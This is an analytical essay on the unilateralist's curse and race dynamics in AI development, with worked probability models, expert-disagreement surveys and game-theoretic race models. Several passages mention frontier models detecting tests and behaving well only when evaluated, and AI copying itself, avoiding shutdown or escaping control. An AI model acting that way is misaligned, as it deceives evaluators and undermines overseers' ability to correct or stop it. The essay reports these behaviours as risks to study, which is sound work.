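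## Which assumptions of the model does AI development break?

AI development breaks all of the model's main assumptions to some degree. Developers share methods and evidence, which weakens the curse. But AI companies attract optimists, earn money by acting and keep growing in number, which strengthens it. In the worked example, five naive actors consider a step worth −1, and at least one of them takes it 58% of the time. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects that figure.

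### Developers tend to make the same mistakes

The model assumes that each actor's error is independent of the others'. Frontier developers' errors are probably correlated, because they read the same research, hire each other's staff and run many of the same tests. They also have similar safety policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to the one Anthropic published first.

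Developers who use the same flawed method can all make the same mistake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A model that behaved well only in tests could look safe to every developer. The break-ins of summer 2026 also look like the result of a shared mistake, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all trusted their test environments too much.

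Using AI to assess AI could make the problem worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Two developers who each consult their own model may therefore get nearly the same opinion.

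A simple way to include shared mistakes is to split each actor's error into a common part, C, and a private part, e, both with a standard normal distribution:

d = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × e.

Here ρ is the correlation between any two actors' errors. Once C is fixed, only the private parts vary, and they are independent, so the earlier formula applies. Averaging over all values of C gives

P = 1 − E[F((−V* − √ρ × C) / √(1 − ρ))^N].

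With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that someone takes the step falls from 58% to about 41%, roughly the same as for three independent actors. With a correlation of 0.9 it is about 26%, and with perfect correlation it is 16%, the same as for a lone actor. The reduction is larger in big groups. At least one of twenty independent actors takes the step 97% of the time, but a correlation of 0.5 lowers that to about 65%.

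But the same correlation weakens the remedies. A majority vote among five actors wrongly approves the step 3% of the time when their errors are independent, and 11% of the time when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Rivals' restraint also becomes weaker evidence against a step, since the rivals may all have been misled in the same direction as the actor. In the case with two careful actors, the right cut-off drops from 0.54 to 0.39. When someone does make the mistake, others are more likely to share it, with an average of 1.9 of the five favouring the step, compared with 1.4 when errors are independent.

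Nobody has measured the correlation between developers' errors, but it is probably well below 1 for the most serious risks. Armstrong argues that rare disasters leave little data, so assessments depend heavily on theory and different actors reach very different conclusions. Anthropic concedes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

### AI companies attract optimists

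The model also assumes that errors average out to zero. If every estimate were too high by half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of the five takes the step would rise from 58% to about 84%, and a lone actor's chance would rise from 16% to 31%. Because optimism bias causes mistakes even when only one actor can act, Bostrom and colleagues call it "unrelated to the curse" in a note to their working paper.

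That holds for a bias everyone shares, but not for one that comes from who becomes an AI developer. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build mostly don't start companies to build it, and they are less likely to join one. So when a developer considers a particular step, many of the people who would have said no are not among those deciding.

The size of this effect depends on how much a person's general outlook on AI influences their judgment of a single step. Suppose the outlook accounts for half the variance in their errors, and only the more optimistic half of potential founders go ahead. The founders' errors then average 0.56 instead of zero. Each founder's error has the same distribution as the larger of two ordinary errors, so five such founders take the step 82% of the time, as often as ten ordinary actors would. The potential founders who stayed out don't affect the result,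 and nobody counts their restraint as evidence.

Bostrom and colleagues noticed a version of this problem when considering who should vote on a risky step. Some people may be unable to take the step only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the ability. Limiting the vote to those who can act would exclude these people and bias the result towards action.

The half-and-half split is only an illustration, since there seems to be no survey comparing people who founded AI companies with people who considered it and declined. The selection also isn't simple, because fear can motivate founders too. OpenAI exists partly because Elon Musk feared what Google's leaders would do with advanced AI. But a founder with that motive still has to believe that one more developer will make things better, and that belief can also be too optimistic.

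Selecting for optimism is useful in most industries. Armstrong points out that a market economy depends on innovators who pursue projects the majority considers worthless, even though the majority is usually right. A typical failed product costs its founders and investors money, but the argument is much weaker when a failure would harm everyone else. Armstrong doesn't extend it to future AI.

### The same step can be safer in different hands

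Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. But the value of releasing an AI model depends on how well the developer tests it, guards its weights and watches for misuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some idea of how much developers differ. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the grades partly reflect how much a company publishes. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. Still, gaps this wide probably make some difference to the effects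 of a release.

Whether this makes the curse stronger depends on how well developers judge their own safeguards. Suppose a release would have a value of +0.5 if a careful developer made it and −1.5 if a careless one did. If both estimate the value of their own release without bias, the careful developer goes ahead 69% of the time and the careless one 7% of the time, which is a fairly good outcome. If the careless developer instead assumes its safeguards are as good as its rival's, it also goes ahead 69% of the time, about ten times as often. This second case seems more realistic, since a company without much of a safety team is poorly equipped to notice gaps in its safeguards.

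Differences in safeguards also give developers a reason to ignore each other's restraint. A developer can assume that its rivals held back because their precautions were worse. Sometimes this will be true, but a developer that wants to proceed also has a motive to believe it.

The assumption that an action has the same effect whoever takes it holds best for publishing an AI system's weights or a method. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the system to remove its safeguards, so it matters less who published them. The original model of the curse needs the least adjustment for these steps, which nobody can reverse.

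The model also assumes that once one actor has taken the step, nothing changes if others follow. In AI development, the number of developers who act matters, because each one's training run or internal use can cause a separate accident. If five developers each run a 5% risk of an accident, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 23%. That would be true even if all five had estimated their own risk perfectly, so this danger is additional to the curse.

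### Many small decisions replace one large one

In the unilateralist's curse model, each actor makes a single yes-or-no choice, but frontier AI developers mostly make incremental ones, such as whether to train a somewhat larger model or give somewhat more people access to it. OpenAI, for example, gave selected partners access to GPT-5.6 before releasing it to the public.

Small steps can make the curse worse, because each one looks nearly harmless. Suppose a step worth −1 is split into ten steps worth −0.1 each, and developers judge each one separately. If the ten errors are independent and add up to an error of the usual size, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the five developers takes any given small step. The average total loss is then 0.91, compared with 0.58 for a single large decision. The loss is larger because the developers never evaluate the ten steps together, even though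 they are just as careful.

Small steps, however, give everyone a chance to learn. If the first step clearly showed that the whole series was harmful, and everyone then stopped, the loss would be only 0.1. This is the best argument for gradual release. It works well for harms that show up early and in proportion to a model's capability, but badly if a model behaves well until it has much more power or access, or if it recognises the tests meant to reveal the problem.

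The evidence also appears to be getting harder to interpret. In 2024, Anthropic said capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale and considered its rough predictions good enough for now. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. If the typical error in the worked example doubled, the chance that someone takes the step would rise from 58% to 84%.

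### The number of developers keeps changing

Bostrom and colleagues' formula assumes that the number of actors is known and fixed. The number of leading AI labs is growing, and nobody knows how many more might join them. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were probably never going to join the leading labs.

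Uncertainty about the number of developers doesn't by itself make the curse worse. If there were either two developers or eight, with equal probability, the chance of a mistaken step would be 52%, slightly less than with five for certain. Growth in the number matters more, because a dangerous step usually remains available after the leading labs have rejected it, and followers reach the same capability some months later. The model should therefore count every developer who will be able to take the step while it still looks attractive. If that is ten developers instead of five, the chance rises to 82%.

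A developer may also reconsider a step it rejected a year earlier, with new staff and new evidence. If the error in its new judgment were completely independent of the error in the old one, the second look would have the same effect as adding another actor. Real reassessments are less independent than that, but the developer must still refuse every time to keep its weights unpublished, since one approval is enough to publish them.

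### Developers do talk to each other

The formula assumes that developers don't communicate, but real developers share a lot of information. They publish research and test results, and they can see what their rivals have released. Anthropic also publishes partly redacted risk reports that explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Even partial sharing of evidence could help a lot. If each of the five developers moved its estimate halfway towards the group's average, the chance that someone takes the step would fall from 58% to about 20%. This reduction is much larger than the one from shared blind spots, because pooling evidence makes the estimates more accurate as well as more alike.

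The information developers share probably isn't enough for them to agree about a project. Published reports mostly cover models that a company has decided to use or release, and include little about ideas it rejected. Sharing evidence about a dangerous training method may require revealing the method. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree about a project after they have all seen and discussed the relevant facts.

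### Developers also want things for themselves

The actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model care only about the common good, but AI companies also want revenue and investment, and may gain privately from moving first. In the formula, a private gain works like an upward bias, because the developer acts whenever its estimate plus the gain is above zero. A gain of half a unit therefore raises the chance of action to 84%, the same as a bias of half a standard deviation. Better evidence can correct a bias, but a developer with a private gain may act even when it knows the step is harmful.

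### What if the step is a good one?

Someone could accept all of these adjustments and still think the curse hardly matters for AI. If advanced AI will cure diseases and make people much richer, the true value of most steps toward it is clearly positive, and more developers make it more likely that someone will take them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a similar case from history, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues doubt that past societies would have done better by following their principle.

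The mathematics supports part of this objection, because a larger group does better than a single developer when good steps are common enough. If the true values of possible steps have a standard deviation of 1, five naive developers do about as well as one when the average value is +0.5, and slightly better when it is +1.

But people disagree about whether the value is positive or negative, both for AI in general and for particular steps. Someone can consistently think that AI will do enormous good and that publishing the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen would be a disaster. The objection also assumes that someone already knows the true value is positive. A developer who goes ahead alone is sure of that too, and its estimate is the one most likely to be too high.

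Past successful inventions are weaker evidence that the next technology will turn out well than their number suggests. Bostrom and colleagues argue in the working paper that past innovations may amount to a single large bet on science, because their outcomes were correlated.

The table lists the assumptions and their effects on the curse. Unless otherwise noted, the last column gives the chance that at least one of five developers takes a step worth −1. That chance is 58% when every assumption holds. The effects interact, so they can't be added up.

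| Assumption | Effect of breaking it in AI development | Size in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Weaker, but votes and rivals' restraint become less reliable | 41% with a correlation of 0.5 |
| No shared bias | Stronger | 84% with an upward bias of 0.5 |
| Both of the above | Slightly stronger | 65% with the same correlation and bias |
| Same value whoever acts | Stronger if careless developers overrate their safeguards; otherwise probably weaker | A careless developer acts 69% of the time instead of 7% |
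| One yes-or-no choice | Stronger if harm stays hidden; weaker if early steps reveal it | Average loss of 0.91 over ten hidden steps, or 0.1 if the first reveals the harm, instead of 0.58 |
| Known, fixed number of actors | Stronger as the number grows | 82% with ten developers |
| No communication | Weaker | 20% if each moves halfway to the average |
| Concern only for the common good | Stronger | 84% with a private gain of 0.5 |

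## Do developers disagree about the facts or about what matters?

So far, the actors in the model have all wanted the same thing and differed only in their estimates. Real developers may also weigh the outcomes differently. People who argue about AI risk seem to disagree mainly about facts, but differences in values can still determine what a developer does when the risk is a few per cent.

Suppose a step brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss D if it goes badly, and the chance of its going badly is p. Its true value is then

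V* = (1 − p) × B − p × D,

which is positive when p is below

B / (B + D).

Two developers could both put the risk of disaster from a step at 5% and still disagree about whether to take it. One thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as success would be good, so the highest risk it will accept is 1/11, or 9.1%, and it goes ahead. The other thinks a disaster would be a hundred times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 1/101, or 1.0%, and it refuses.

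B and D depend partly on facts too, such as how many diseases an AI system would help cure. But no experiment will determine how many cures would justify a 1% chance of killing everyone, because that is a question of values.

### Without shared values there is no single true value

Developers who differ only in their estimates are estimating the same V*, and some come closer to it than others. If their weights differ, each has its own V*, so in the example the step is worth 0.45B to one developer and −4.05B to the other. The most permissive developer still decides for everyone, much as the most optimistic one does in the original model. But to say that such steps happen too often, we need a rule for weighing different people's interests, and reasonable rules can conflict.

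Suppose five developers agree that a step carries a 2.5% risk of disaster, but judge the loss from disaster to be 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100 times the benefit of success. Two would go ahead and three would refuse, so a majority vote rejects the step. Averaging their interests gives no clear answer, because the result depends on how their values are put on a common scale, and no fact about AI determines which scale is right. If success counts as equally good for all five, the average loss is 52 times the benefit, and the step is harmful because its risk is above the 1.9% threshold at which expected loss equals expected benefit. If disaster counts as equally bad for all five, the average benefit is about 3.6% of the loss, which raises the threshold to 3.4% and makes the step worth taking.

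Sharing evidence helps less here too. If it showed that the risk was below 1.0% or above 9.1%, the original two developers would agree on whether to proceed, but anywhere in between they would still disagree. Restraint also becomes harder to interpret. If the stricter developer holds back, the other learns only that its rival puts the risk above 1.0%, which doesn't give it a reason to stop.

### Rational people can still disagree about the facts

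A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to rule out lasting disagreement about probabilities. As Bostrom and colleagues state it, rational Bayesian agents must reach identical probabilities if they started from identical priors and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The agents don't have to share their evidence. If a developer learns that an equally rational rival with the same starting beliefs puts the risk higher, it can infer that the rival has seen something worrying. The rival can infer that the developer has seen something reassuring, and they can't both keep their original estimates once those estimates are common knowledge.

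The assumption of identical priors is doubtful. Suppose one developer starts out thinking that a new kind of model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and another starts at 20%. Both then see a test result that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to 2.9% and the second to 43%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to about 40. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that actors can easily make their honest estimates common knowledge. A company that would profit from a release has a reason to understate the danger.

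Developers with different priors disagree about whether the model is dangerous, which is a question of fact rather than values, so the unilateralist's curse applies as before. But they may need a long discussion to reach agreement. The theorem covers only probabilities, so it does not resolve disagreements about how to weigh the outcomes.

### Eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a direct attempt to find out why thoughtful people disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and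 by others in the effective altruism movement. The organisers asked the two groups to work together to identify cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

The participants were forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. The gap remained even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well.

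One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the others.

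Their starting assumptions were further apart. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. These look very much like different priors, which suggests that Aumann's theorem offers little practical help.

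The two groups' estimates are so far apart that changing the weights would rarely lead them to the same decision. A developer would accept a 20% risk only if it set D below 4 times B, and would refuse a 0.12% risk only if it set D above about 830 times B. At any ratio between those figures, someone with the sceptics' median estimate would go ahead and someone with the worried group's would not. This comparison treats a forecast about AI as a whole as the risk of a single step. The institute also chose people because they disagreed, so real developers' estimates may be much closer together, in which case differences in values would matter more.

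How much the two groups disagree also depends on the date in the question. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. These outcomes are broader than the catastrophe in their forecasts for 2100, but someone who cares about the distant future as much as the present would still find the two groups fairly close.

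### Is AI a tool or an agent?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster saw future AI as an agent that may escape control and expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. Nearly all of these are beliefs about how AI will behave. Field also asked whether AI systems might deserve moral concern, which is more of a value question, and the answers had little connection with the other beliefs.

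Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

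But the direction of cause is unclear, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Field also gave each participant one of four short readings at random, and none clearly changed their minds. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the few safety researchers who took part came from a single fellowship programme.

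Field also found that people who wanted artificial general intelligence soon were more likely to agree that people can always switch a misbehaving AI off. Their average agreement was 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Confidence in the off switch is a good reason to want faster progress, but people may also find it easier to believe the switch will work because they want faster progress. In that case, a difference in values would show up in a survey as a disagreement about facts.

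Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. They looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if two speakers settled everything else. Of the root disagreements about existential risk, about 40% concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. Values played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about what a good relationship is.

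This supports the view that the dispute is mainly factual, though the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises because speakers often leave their values unstated. The method may also miss the values that matter most here. Koçak and colleagues note that Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable. Two people can agree on that and still differ on how much risk of extinction they would accept, with one setting the limit at 0.1% and the other at 5%. The risk estimates that some company leaders have published don't show what risk those leaders would accept either.

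### The acceptable risk can swing from 2% to 35%

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how far apart thresholds can be even when everyone agrees about what AI will do. In the paper's economic model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

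How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and a 57% rise in consumption is enough. People should then stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If γ is 3, they should stop when that risk reaches 2%.

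Facts still matter a great deal. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is below six, so for all three values of γ, people shouldn't use the AI at all.

In a second version of the model, everyone faces a single risk of extinction when the AI comes into use. The highest acceptable risk, shown in the table, is B/(B + D), where D is the value of the future without AI and B is the value AI would add.

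| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% yearly growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% yearly growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The cut-offs for growth alone correspond to a D of about 1.9, 19 and 52 times B. With a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk, because wellbeing is already fairly close to its ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk, because both the gain and the possible loss are years of life. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

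Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones finds that, with a γ of 2 and unlimited consumption, discounting the future less lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates. If AI halves death rates, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would benefit from longer lives.

γ is partly a factual matter, because economists can estimate it from how people save and insure themselves. But applying those estimates to the survival of humanity is a moral judgment. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, since they have more to gain from growth. A wealthy founder could therefore have a stricter threshold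 than many of the people their decision affects.

### Who may take the risk for everyone else?

Some people in AI may accept a risk of extinction because they don't think human extinction would end everything valuable. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes this charge against utilitarians at AI companies in his essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing and gives no species priority. If AI systems could be conscious, happier than people and far more numerous, the theory could favour replacing people with them. Someone who holds this view would use a smaller D in the rule above. If a flourishing AI civilisation would make up for half of what extinction destroys, D falls from 100 times B to 50 times B, and the threshold rises from 1.0% to 2.0%. If it would make up for everything, any risk is acceptable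 under the rule.

The evidence that such views guide decisions is weak. Hendrycks cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because it will be fitter to survive. If the 10% applied to the heads of five developers picked at random, there would be a 41% chance that at least one held that view. But the 10% is only a guess, and company heads are not a random sample of AI professionals. For the employees he names, Hendrycks relies largely on friendships, marriages and past ties to effective altruism, and he concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. He worries about what they would do if forced to choose, for example if the public voted to limit AI's power and a utilitarian could release a system that would override the vote.

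Utilitarians can reasonably reply that their theory usually makes extinction look worse, because it counts all the future generations who would never live. This reply is weaker for anyone who expects AI successors to live equally good lives. Utilitarians can also point out that an unpopular conclusion doesn't refute a moral theory. But Hendrycks also objects to a small group gambling with civilisation, and that objection holds even if utilitarianism is true. It also applies to Eigenism, his preferred alternative, in which people give more weight to those they are closely connected with. A developer who followed Eigenism could give too little weight to the strangers who would suffer most of the harm.

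Other people would accept a moderate risk for the sake of those alive now, many of whom will die of diseases that a superintelligent AI might cure. They think never building it would be the greater loss. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* shows how much the acceptable risk depends on whose survival counts. In its example, the risk of deploying the AI falls by a tenth each year, while humanity has a 0.1% yearly chance of going extinct for other reasons. Waiting is then worthwhile until the deployment risk falls to about 1%. But someone who cares only about their own survival, and has a 1% chance of dying each year, should stop waiting when the deployment risk reaches about 9%. With a 5% chance of dying each year, as in very old age, they should stop at about 34%.

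Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, shares some of this outlook. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he and Nate Soares agree that never creating smarter-than-human minds would be a great tragedy. They deny that the choice is between now and never, because people could take the time to build such minds safely. This is a strong reply to anyone who compares a risky launch with no launch at all, but a weaker one to someone who counts the people who would die during the delay. The argument with that person is again about facts, because the answer depends on how much risk each year of waiting removes.

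A stricter view is that a developer should refuse to take almost any serious risk on other people's behalf, however large the expected benefit. A surgeon who thinks an operation with a 5% risk of death is worthwhile still needs the patient's consent, and nobody has asked the billions of people whom an AI catastrophe would kill. One of the forecasting project's sceptics called 1% a high risk, and another thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. So people who disagree sharply about the size of the risk can still agree that it is too high.

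The best reply is that refusing also affects people who haven't consented, including patients who would have survived with a treatment that AI made possible. And if every person at risk had a veto, the most fearful person on earth would decide for everyone, which is the blocking case on the largest possible scale. This reply doesn't defeat a weaker version of the view, which gives the people at risk a say through some collective decision but not individual vetoes. A developer with a threshold of 9.1% would then have to persuade others to accept it before acting on it.

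## Is this a curse or a race?

The way AI companies described their position in 2026 fits a race better than the unilateralist's curse, although the two can occur together. In a race, each developer gains privately by moving before the others, so it may take a step that everyone, including itself, knows is harmful. Under the curse, a developer takes a harmful step because it mistakenly thinks the step is good. Sharing evidence can correct that mistake, but it won't stop a developer that already knows the facts and expects to gain.

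Suppose two developers both know that a step would do 10 units of harm to the world. Whoever takes it first gains 15 units of money and influence, taken from other people. Each developer counts both the harm to the world and its own gain. If both act, the harm still happens only once, and each is equally likely to be first. The table shows one developer's payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival acts |
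|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Developer acts | +5 | −2.5 |

Each developer does better by acting, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, acting yields 5 instead of 0, and if the rival acts, it yields −2.5 instead of −10. Both developers therefore act and end up with −2.5, when both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises without either developer misjudging anything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) notes, in a review of earlier work, that such dilemmas persist even when everyone understands the collective harm.

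Now suppose nobody gains privately and the step's true value is −5. One developer estimates −6 and holds back, while the other estimates +2 and acts. If they had shared their estimates and given them equal weight, they would have settled on −2 and neither would have acted. In the first case, sharing estimates would have changed nothing, because they already agreed.

AI development may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. They argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If they are right, the developer in the table is choosing between 0, where both hold back, and −2.5, where both act.

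### Knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

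A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

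s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting its precautions.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

| What teams know about capability | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
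| Their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the 60% figure to 20%. Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk, though. If capability matters much more than precautions (a µ of 10) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams skimp on precautions in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

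When every team's capability is public, the leading team bases its level of safety on its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster to avoid being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information" and find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about capability.

This is compatible with the remedy for the unilateralist's curse because the two results concern different information. The racing teams know exactly how much risk remains after their precautions, and they learn how close their rivals are. Under the unilateralist's curse, actors lack each other's evidence about whether the step is harmful. A detailed test report may convince rivals that a type of model is dangerous and also show them how far behind they are, so it could both prevent a mistake and speed up a race.

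### Does a worse catastrophe slow a race down?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. Two players, such as the United States and China, are deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deploying costs I and wins a prize worth V if the AI is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

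- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels out. A player therefore deploys whenever the prize exceeds I/π, but expects an overall gain only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect a net loss.

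If I is 1, π is 80% and D is 20, a player deploys for any prize above 1.25 but expects to gain overall only if the prize is above 6.25. Doubling D to 40 raises the prize needed for an expected gain to 11.25, but the player still deploys for any prize above 1.25. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, though it might if it led to new rules.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at once and just as dangerously. If both could wait, a player would compare deploying with a payoff of zero, and D would count in full. Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way. In a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon looked at the decision before a race begins. According to Tan, they found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

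*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other's choices. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' full speed. A catastrophe can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with safety research.

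In one of their numerical examples, the firms can't sustain pacing if the hazard rate from racing, roughly the rate at which a catastrophe arrives, is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of what the rival does is not. Greater danger therefore encourages restraint, the opposite of Tan's result, because a firm that slows down can reduce the risk and its rival can respond in kind.

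Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to ordinary AI development, in which companies build one model after another and watch what their rivals release. Tan's assumptions better fit a final sprint in which each side expects the other to deploy within days.

The ability to respond also changes the effect of information. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to anything they see later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, but when they see each other's progress only after a delay, they keep pacing at intermediate danger only if the delay is short. A long delay lets a firm build up a lead before its rival notices, so openness about capability helps. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while rivals are far from deployment and to set off a sprint when one gets close.

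### The most worried player moves first

Tan then considers a player who believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's. Letting the rival go first now means a higher chance of catastrophe, so D no longer cancels out. The advantage of deploying first becomes

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival)).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". In the example with a D of 20, suppose a player thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 78%. The prize needed to make it deploy falls from 1.25 to 0.75. If the player thinks the rival's AI is only 75% likely to be safe, the prize needed falls to zero, so the player would deploy for no gain just to stop the rival from going first. A larger D strengthens the effect, as long as the player thinks its own AI is safer.

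Tan's description of this result as a formalisation of the unilateralist's curse is misleading. Under the curse, the actor who sees the least harm in a step takes it, whereas in Tan's model the player who fears catastrophe most has the strongest reason to hurry. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it, but the saviour premium exists only because the value depends on who takes it. Nor does the premium require a mistake. If the rival really is more careless and about to deploy, going first makes everyone safer.

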